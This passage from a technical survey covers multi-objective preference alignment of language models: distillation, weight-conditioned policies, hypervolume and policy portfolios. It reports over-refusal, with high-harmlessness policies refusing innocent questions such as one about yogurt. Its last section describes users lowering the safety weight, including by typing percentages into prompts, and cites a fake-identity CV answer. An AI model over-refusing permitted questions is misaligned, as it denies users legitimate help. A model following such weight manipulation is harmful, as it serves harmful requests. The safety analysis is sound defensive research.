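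Language models normally sample their responses, so the proof for randomised policies is the relevant one. A KL penalty doesn't change this, since mixing two policies never gives a larger divergence than the average of theirs. However, the proof assumes that training can set every probability freely and find the true optimum, and training a real network may do neither. Lu and colleagues point to the complicated relation between a model's parameters and its rewards. That relation could leave dents in a measured front, but it doesn't show that weighted sums cause them. A developer who finds a dent can fill it by choosing at random, for each prompt, between the two models on either side of it.

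Qiu and colleagues also object that weights can give poor control. Suppose one response scores 0.2 and 0.8 on two rewards and another scores 0.8 and 0.2. With equal weights, every mixture of the two is equally good, and with any other weights the best policy always gives the response that scores higher on the more heavily weighted reward. A KL penalty largely fixes this. If the reference model gives both responses equally often and $\beta$ is 0.1, raising the first weight from 0.5 to 0.6 moves the second response's share from 50% to 77%, instead of to 100%.

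Randomising has a real drawback, though. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses that score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) for helpfulness and safety. If the weights add up to 1, the third response always has a weighted sum of 0.4 and one of the others always has at least 0.5, so no choice of weights makes the third the best. An even mix of the first two also beats it, with an average of 0.5 on each objective. By the usual definition, then, the third response isn't on the front, and weighted sums haven't missed a point on the front by passing it over. But every response drawn from the mix scores 0 on either helpfulness or safety, while the third scores 0.4 on both.

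Yet only the third response gives every user some of both. Under the mix, half the users get a helpful but unsafe answer and the other half get a safe but unhelpful one. That variety may be fine for humour and formality, but it matters for safety, because one user's careful answer doesn't help the user who got a dangerous one.

Changing how the average rewards are combined does not solve this. Qiu and colleagues recommend Tchebycheff scalarization, which minimises the largest weighted shortfall from the best achievable score. With equal weights, it still ranks the mix, which falls short by 0.5 on each objective, above the third response, which falls short by 0.6. To favour the third response, the developer has to combine each response's scores non-linearly before averaging. For example, multiplying the scores gives the third response 0.16 and the other two 0.

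### Distilling specialists into one model

In 2026 several developers of large models trained separate specialists and then combined them, mostly by *distillation* rather than by averaging parameters. In distillation, a student model learns to imitate the predictions of teacher models. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes one version called multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD).

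Xiaomi first fine-tuned one general model. It then trained specialists from that model with reinforcement learning, for search, coding, tool use, mathematics, general reasoning and safety. In the last stage, the student writes a response to a prompt, and the teacher for that kind of prompt scores every token. The training signal for token $y_t$ is

$$A_t = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} + \alpha\, A_{\text{reward}}$$

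If the teacher gives the token a probability of 60% and the student gives it 30%, the first term is 0.69, and the student learns to use that token more often. The second term adds an ordinary reward for the whole response. On-policy means the student learns from its own responses, so it gets corrections for the mistakes it makes.

The student matched or beat its best teacher on eight of 12 benchmarks. It scored well below its best teacher on web browsing (45.4 against 51.7), and its creative writing score fell from 90.1 before distillation to 86.2 after. None of the benchmarks measured safety, so they don't show how much of the safety teacher's training the student retained.

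In *MOPD*, Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared the method with competing methods on a smaller model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. They trained three specialists and measured how much of each one's improvement the combined model kept, shown as percentages in the table.

| Method | Mathematics | Instruction following | Software engineering | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging the parameters | 40 | 33 | 25 | 33 |
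| Training on one domain after another | 57 | 98 | 78 | 78 |
| Fine-tuning on the teachers' responses | 81 | 101 | 65 | 82 |
| Adding up the parameter changes | 73 | 100 | 84 | 86 |
| Reinforcement learning on all domains together | 89 | 91 | 84 | 88 |
| MOPD | 91 | 95 | 95 | 94 |

Plain averaging kept almost exactly a third of the gains, which makes sense because averaging three models shrinks each one's changes to a third. Adding the changes with larger coefficients (task arithmetic) avoids most of this loss.

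MOPD's lead over joint reinforcement learning is less certain than it looks. Most of it comes from software engineering, where MOPD solved 50.4% of the tasks and joint training solved 48.8% in a single evaluation. Ma and colleagues also say that MOPD needs far fewer training examples, but their count leaves out the examples used to train the teachers. The practical benefits are clearer. Separate teams can train the specialists at the same time, and one failed run doesn't stop the others.

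Distillation depends on a shared starting point too. When Ma and colleagues replaced the mathematics specialist with a much larger and stronger model from elsewhere, the student got worse at mathematics than before distillation. In one variant of the training, its accuracy on a competition exam fell from 45% to 1%.

DeepSeek distilled more than ten teacher models into its V4 models. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), distillation avoids the performance loss that often comes with merging parameters or with reinforcement learning on mixed tasks. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade 2 takes a similar approach, according to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026).

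Later work uses merging as a first step before distillation. In *Branch and Consolidate* (2026), the student starts as a merger of six specialists in text and images, then learns from them by distillation. It kept 97% of their average gain, compared with 80% for the best earlier method. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026), which also studies merged starting points, cites a finding that merging alone recovers most of the gains.

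### Skills across tasks and aims within one answer

Combining a mathematics specialist with a coding specialist is easier than balancing helpfulness with safety, because each mathematics or coding prompt needs only the teacher for that subject. The two skills compete for the model's parameters, but the teachers never set conflicting targets for the same answer. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a system with twelve teachers, including ones for safety and human preference, that sends each prompt to exactly one of them.

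A request that could serve a harmless or a harmful purpose has no single right teacher. If the system sends it to the safety teacher, the student copies that teacher's balance between caution and helpfulness, which someone still had to choose when setting the teacher's rewards. This routing resembles Llama 2's rule for tagged prompts and has the same weakness, because a prompt sent to the wrong teacher gets the wrong priorities. Users also can't adjust the balance in the finished student, as they can with a soup.

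Distillation could in principle balance several aims in one answer. The loss in *DeepSeek-V4* is a weighted sum of the student's KL divergences from its teachers. If several teachers scored the same responses, with weights that sum to one, a little algebra gives

$$\sum_i w_i\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_i) = \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \bar\pi) + \text{constant}, \qquad \bar\pi \propto \prod_i \pi_i^{\,w_i}$$

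The best student would be $\bar\pi$, the same combination that MOD computes, but in a single model that needs no extra compute to run. *DeepSeek-V4* instead uses the loss to have the student learn from whichever expert suits the task. A developer who used the loss to balance helpfulness and safety would have to choose the weights before distillation and distill again to change them.

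## One model that takes the weights as input

A *weight-conditioned policy* is a single model that reads the desired weights along with the prompt, so training can directly cover the in-between balances that merging only approximates. For each training prompt, the algorithm draws a set of weights $\mathbf{w}$ from some distribution $p$, gives them to the model, and uses the same weights to score the response:

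$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{w} \sim p}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x, \mathbf{w})}\big[\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{r}(x,y)\big]$$

A KL penalty usually applies as well. No objective has a protected position, because whoever sets the weights decides which one comes first.

### Target scores and directions

Rewards-in-Context (2024) puts target scores in the prompt instead of weights. The developer scores existing responses, writes each response's scores in front of its prompt, and fine-tunes the model to produce that response. After training, the user puts the scores they want in front of a new prompt.

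Some combinations of scores are unattainable, though. *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a summary of *Romeo and Juliet* that scores 10 for helpfulness and 1 for verbosity. Such a summary may be impossible to write, and a model trained on target scores may respond unpredictably when asked for one.

Wang and colleagues' own method, Directional Preference Alignment, takes a set of weights for how much the user values each objective relative to the others. The weights can be negative, and their squares add up to one. With weights of 0.8 on helpfulness and −0.6 on verbosity, a response that scores 70 and 60 gets a total of 20, while a less verbose one that scores 60 and 40 gets 24. For each prompt, they drew five sets of weights, sampled 16 responses for each set, and fine-tuned Mistral-7B on the best of every 16. They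 ran four rounds, at about 60 GPU-hours each. The resulting model offered clearly better trade-offs than a DPO model from the same starting point when scored by their own reward model. It was only about level with the DPO model when GPT-4 Turbo was the judge, so some of the gain was probably specific to the reward model.

### MO-ODPO

Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, combined weights in the prompt with DPO. Their method, MO-ODPO, is "online" because the model writes new responses throughout training. A training step goes as follows:

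1. Draw a set of weights and round them to one decimal place.
2. Put the weights in front of the prompt and sample two responses.
3. Score both responses with each objective's reward model, which sees only the original prompt.
4. Add up the weighted scores and label the response with the higher total as preferred.
5. Update the model on this pair with the ordinary DPO loss.

The same two responses can get opposite labels under different weights. Suppose one scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness, and the other scores 0.4 and 0.9. With weights of 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on harmlessness, the totals are 0.78 and 0.50, so the first wins. With the weights swapped, they are 0.42 and 0.80, so the second wins. The label flips at a helpfulness weight of about 0.55. The label depends only on which total is higher, so a win by 0.66 to 0.60 produces the same label as a win by 0.78 to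 0.50.

Gupta and colleagues trained two sizes of Google's PaLM 2 on two tasks: being a helpful and harmless assistant, and writing good summaries that are factually consistent with the source. With about the same compute, MO-ODPO achieved a better Pareto front than rewarded soups, Rewards-in-Context, and reinforcement learning with weights in the prompt. A soup of models trained with online DPO reached higher scores on each single objective, but its trade-offs between objectives were worse.

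MO-ODPO also beat every baseline, by margins of 3% to 15%, in a comparison of 1,000 responses judged by Gemini 1.0 Ultra. The smallest lead was over the reinforcement learning baseline, which also takes the weights in its prompt, so much of the benefit may come from conditioning on the weights rather than from DPO.

MO-ODPO draws its weights from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of numbers that add up to one. Its parameter $\alpha$ controls how uneven the weights are. At $\alpha = 1$ every set of weights is equally likely, lower values favour extreme weights, and higher values favour nearly equal ones. On the assistant task, a low $\alpha$ produced a model that could be helpful or harmless but could not balance the two. On summaries, a high $\alpha$ produced a model that gave nearly the same trade-off whatever the weights. The best values were 1.0 for the assistant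 task and 0.7 for summaries, and a developer would have to find them by trial and error.

### Choosing the training weights with an adversary

*Which Preferences to Train On?*, from October 2026, tries to remove that search. Its method, MAESTRO, trains a model with PPO and states the weights as percentages at the start of the prompt. The researchers first confirmed that no single $\alpha$ works for every pair of objectives. Of the three values they tested, 5 was the best for harmlessness and helpfulness, but it collapsed the front for humour and helpfulness, where 0.5 restored it.

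Training on a fixed distribution of weights can also leave the model performing poorly at some of them, because training maximises the average reward. Suppose 10% of the training weights fall in a region where good responses are hard to learn. A change that raises the weighted reward by 0.1 everywhere else and lowers it by 0.1 in that region raises the average by 0.08, so training pushes the model towards that change.

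MAESTRO therefore adds an adversary, which shifts the distribution towards weights where the policy does badly:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\boldsymbol\alpha}\; \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{w} \sim \mathrm{Dir}(\boldsymbol\alpha)}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x, \mathbf{w})}\big[\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{r}(x,y)\big]$$

Here $\boldsymbol\alpha$ has one entry per objective, and raising an entry makes high weights on that objective more common. The adversary chooses a whole distribution because training on only the worst set of weights would leave out all the others and shift abruptly whenever the worst set changed.

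Training alternates between the adversary and the policy. The model first answers eight prompts, with weights from the current distribution. MAESTRO converts each reward into a score between 0 and 1 by comparing it with the other seven, which stops an objective from dominating because of its units. The weighted sum of these scores is $R_j$ for response $j$. The adversary then updates each entry of $\boldsymbol\alpha$:

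$$g_i = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{j=1}^{8} (R_j - \bar R)\,\big(\log w_{j,i} - \mathbb{E}[\log w_i]\big), \qquad \alpha_i \leftarrow \alpha_i\, e^{-\eta g_i}$$

If responses with a high weight on objective $i$ score above the batch average $\bar R$, then $g_i$ is positive, $\alpha_i$ falls, and high weights on that objective are sampled less often. Finally, the model answers 64 more prompts with weights from the new distribution, and PPO trains it on the weighted rewards.

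The adversary changes $\boldsymbol\alpha$ slowly. Suppose $\boldsymbol\alpha = (1, 1)$, so that the average of $\log w_i$ is −1, and the step size is the default 0.1. A response with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 that scores 0.2 above average contributes 0.18 to the first sum and −0.26 to the second. Even if those were the averages over the whole batch, one step would only change $\boldsymbol\alpha$ to (0.98, 1.03), lowering the average weight on the first objective from 0.50 to 0.49.

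The problem is that the adversary searches for the weights with the lowest weighted reward, not those where the policy falls furthest short of what is achievable. In the two-response example from the first section, the best policies earn 1.73 and 1.76 when all the weight is on one objective, but only 1.31 with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, because a compromise can't be the best at both. The adversary would therefore move towards balanced weights even if the policy were already perfect there. *Which Preferences to Train On?* reports that weighted rewards were lowest near equal weights and that the adversary concentrated on such trade-offs. This is hard to reconcile with the humour result, where a fixed distribution near equal weights performed worst of the three. The method works well in practice, but the explanation of why seems incomplete.

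### Hypervolume

Hypervolume, the volume of outcomes that a front dominates (or the area, with two objectives), is measured from a chosen reference point.

Suppose three settings of a model score (4, 1), (3, 3) and (1, 4) for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the reference point is (0, 0). For helpfulness between 0 and 1, the front reaches a harmlessness of 4. Between 1 and 3 it reaches 3, and between 3 and 4 it reaches 1. The hypervolume is

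$$1 \times 4 + 2 \times 3 + 1 \times 1 = 11$$

Without the middle setting, it would be 7. Adding a fourth setting at (2, 2) would not change it, because (3, 3) is better on both objectives.

The reference point affects the comparison. Moving it to (−2, −2) changes the two totals to 31 and 27, so the middle setting adds 15% instead of 57%. Hypervolumes from different papers are therefore not comparable. Hypervolume also doesn't measure whether each setting gives users what they asked for. If the model were most helpful when asked to be harmless and vice versa, its hypervolume would be the same.

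### MAESTRO's results

All the methods in the table started from Llama-2-7B, a model from 2023. Panacea is an earlier method that takes the weights as input and applies them inside small added layers. "Lowest" is the weighted reward at the weights where the method did worst. The figures are averages over five random seeds.

| Method | Harmless and helpful: hypervolume | Lowest | Humorous and helpful: hypervolume | Lowest | Good and faithful summaries: hypervolume | Lowest |
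|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soup | 8.79 | 0.29 | 5.54 | 0.35 | 0.92 | −0.27 |
| Bone soup | 9.48 | 0.41 | 6.98 | 0.67 | 1.47 | −0.18 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 6.60 | 0.02 | 4.55 | −0.05 | 1.32 | −0.24 |
| Panacea | 7.72 | 0.32 | 4.46 | 0.20 | 0.79 | −0.62 |
| MAESTRO | 10.59 | 0.76 | 8.87 | 1.08 | 1.48 | −0.28 |

MAESTRO clearly outperformed the other methods on the first two pairs of objectives, which used prompts from BeaverTails. On summaries of Reddit posts, its hypervolume matched the bone soup's, and its average weighted reward ranked third.

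The benefit from the adversary itself varied. On prompts from Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data, the best fixed distribution covered the same range of harmlessness and helpfulness as MAESTRO, with somewhat worse trade-offs. On humour and helpfulness, MAESTRO beat all three fixed distributions by a wide margin, although testing only three values of $\alpha$ is a limited search.

Reward models did all the scoring, but the researchers repeated the harmlessness and helpfulness comparison with reward models that had not been used in training. MAESTRO stayed ahead, while Rewards-in-Context fell far behind. The new scores also revealed that, under every method, policies with a high harmlessness weight refused innocent questions among Anthropic's prompts, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. The original reward model had been rewarding these refusals.

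MO-ODPO is missing from the table because the researchers could not get it to produce a range of trade-offs on Llama-2-7B. They attribute this to their setup, which trained a smaller model for less time and updated only a small set of added parameters. In MO-ODPO, the weights can change a label only if each of the model's two responses is better than the other on one of the two objectives, so a model whose responses vary little at the start has little to learn from.

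### Weights in the parameters

The weights can also enter through the model's parameters. In LambdaMix, which Karouzos and Aletras (2026), in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, introduced in November, each objective has its own adapter, a small matrix $\Delta_i$ added to the frozen parameters $W_0$ of each adapted layer:

$$W(\mathbf{w}) = W_0 + c \sum_i w_i\, \Delta_i$$

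where $c$ is a constant. This looks like a rewarded soup, but the adapters train together. The same weights mix the adapters that write a response and combine the rewards that score it, so the adapters learn under the mixtures that users will later request. Training starts with equal weights and gradually widens the range.

On Qwen3.5-9B, LambdaMix had a hypervolume of 0.87 for helpfulness and harmlessness, compared with 0.78 for a model given the objective weights in its prompt. Changing the weights moved LambdaMix's average helpfulness by up to 1.93 points and the other model's by 0.30. LambdaMix also had the highest hypervolume on two other Qwen models, but a method that routes between separately trained adapters did better on Olmo 3 7B.

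It is unclear which way of supplying the weights is better. MAESTRO, which puts them in the prompt, beat Panacea, which supplies them through added parameters. But LambdaMix's adapters beat putting the weights in the prompt. Karouzos and Aletras did not test MAESTRO.

### A small portfolio of policies

A developer may not need a model for every possible weighting if a few fixed policies come close enough. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026), in *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, propose an algorithm called PALM that finds such a portfolio. For every set of weights, the portfolio $P$ contains at least one policy $\pi$ with

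$$J_{\mathbf{w}}(\pi) \;\ge\; (1-\varepsilon)\,\max_{\pi'} J_{\mathbf{w}}(\pi') - \delta$$

where $J_{\mathbf{w}}$ is the expected weighted reward minus any KL penalty, and $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are the allowed errors.

PALM lays a grid over the possible weights but trains a policy for a grid point only when the existing policies might not be good enough there. It can often check this without training, because the best achievable value at intermediate weights is never higher than the corresponding average of the best values around them. If the best value is 10 with all the weight on helpfulness and 8 with all of it on safety, it can't exceed 9 at equal weights. A policy that scores 8.7 there is at least 96% as good as the best. Finally, PALM discards policies that the others make redundant.

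With $d$ objectives and precision settings $\mu$ and $a$, the portfolio has at most

$$d\left(2 + \frac{6}{\mu}\ln\frac{1}{a}\right)^{d-1}$$

policies, and $\varepsilon$ is at most $2\mu$. This bound is very loose. With $\mu = 0.1$ and $a = 0.01$, it allows about 560 policies for two objectives and over 230,000 for three. The portfolios in the experiments were far smaller.

| Task | Objectives | Grid points | Policies tried | Policies kept |
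|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 2 | 13 | 6–13 | 3 |
| Safety | 2 | 25 | 8 | 4 |
| Assistant | 3 | 61 | 14 | 6 |
| HelpSteer | 4 | 14,911 | 11–12 | 5 |

For the safety and assistant tasks, Kim and colleagues used MOD to combine the predictions of existing specialists, so they could try new weights without training. PALM's portfolios generally had smaller worst-case errors than portfolios with evenly spaced weights, although PALM tried more policies to find them. In one example, a policy with equal weights gave almost the same answer as one with all the weight on a single objective, so an evenly spaced portfolio of three policies offered only two distinct behaviours.

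The guarantee covers only the weighted reward, not how that reward is split between the objectives. At equal weights, a policy that scores 9 for helpfulness and 1 for safety has the same weighted reward as one that scores 5 for both. A user who asks for balance could therefore get a lopsided policy that meets the guarantee.

### Costs, and when one setting is enough

On BeaverTails, MAESTRO took 9.0 GPU-hours to train. MORLHF took 101.9 to train models for 11 sets of weights, or about 9.3 each, so MAESTRO covered every weighting in no more GPU time than MORLHF needed for one. *One Model for All*, which also puts the weights in the prompt, describes its training compute as comparable to that of ordinary RLHF with one objective. But a single run spreads its updates over all the weightings, so with enough training, a model trained for one fixed weighting should do at least as well at that weighting.

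Serving costs differ more. MAESTRO stores one model and adds a few sentences of instructions to each prompt. A PALM portfolio of fine-tuned models requires the developer to store and serve several models. LambdaMix needs only one base model and its adapters, but Gupta and colleagues warn that mixing parameters separately for each request gets expensive when users want many different weights. Testing may cost more than any of this. A developer who offers 11 settings must check 11 behaviours, and Kim and colleagues cite the expense of human review and red-teaming as a reason to keep the number small.

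A Pareto front is useful when users need different balances, or when the developer doesn't yet know which balance is right. In the second case, the developer can compare a few candidates and release one. If a product has one policy on safety and length for all users, a single well-tested setting is enough and much easier to vouch for.

One setting of the weights is also enough when the objectives barely conflict. A developer can check this before training by scoring a sample of responses with both reward models and counting how often they rank a pair in the same order. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, the harmlessness and helpfulness models agreed on only 26% of pairs, so there was a trade-off to adjust. Two models for summaries agreed on 44%, close to the 50% expected if they were unrelated. With those two rewards, MAESTRO's front shrank to a single point, and even MORLHF's separately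 trained policies barely differed.

### Letting users lower the safety weight

A user who controls the weights can set harmlessness to zero. Lowering the harmlessness weight sometimes produces a better answer. When a user asked which animals they could hunt for fun, the MAESTRO model refused at full harmlessness weight. At equal weights, it listed common game animals and added a reminder about licences and local laws.

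An example from Gupta and colleagues shows the risk. A user asks how to get a job as a bank teller with a fake identity. With weights of 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on harmlessness, the reinforcement learning baseline suggested a fake CV with made-up skills. The Rewards-in-Context model also suggested one, but added that getting caught could mean a lot of trouble. The MO-ODPO model advised against the plan.

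Karouzos and Aletras acknowledge that users of LambdaMix can lower the harmlessness weight, and recommend that developers test the available settings and restrict them where necessary. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes a reward model that infers a user's preferences from a few examples, and reports that examples with reversed safety labels could make the model prefer harmful behaviour. It recommends restricting access to such examples, monitoring for misuse, and keeping safety filters active whatever the user prefers. *Which Preferences to Train On?* does not discuss who should be allowed to set the weights.

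A minimum safety weight is a weak safeguard by itself. Gupta and colleagues caution that weights influence outcomes but don't guarantee them, and the bank-teller answers differed widely at similar settings. If the weights are plain text in the prompt, a user might get around the minimum by typing different percentages into the question. That wouldn't work on LambdaMix, because text in the prompt can't change its mixture of adapters. Training only on weights above the minimum would help with either design, because it wouldn't teach the model to follow unsafe settings.

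*One Model for All* adds a penalty when the model's normalised rewards differ too much from the weights. An average response has a normalised reward of 1, so a harmlessness weight of 0 sets a target two standard deviations below average. By these formulas, a low harmlessness weight can push the model towards harmful responses, rather than just making it ignore harm.

It is safer to leave harmlessness out of the adjustable weights. A developer could keep harm below a fixed limit, as Safe RLHF does, and let users adjust humour, length and formality.
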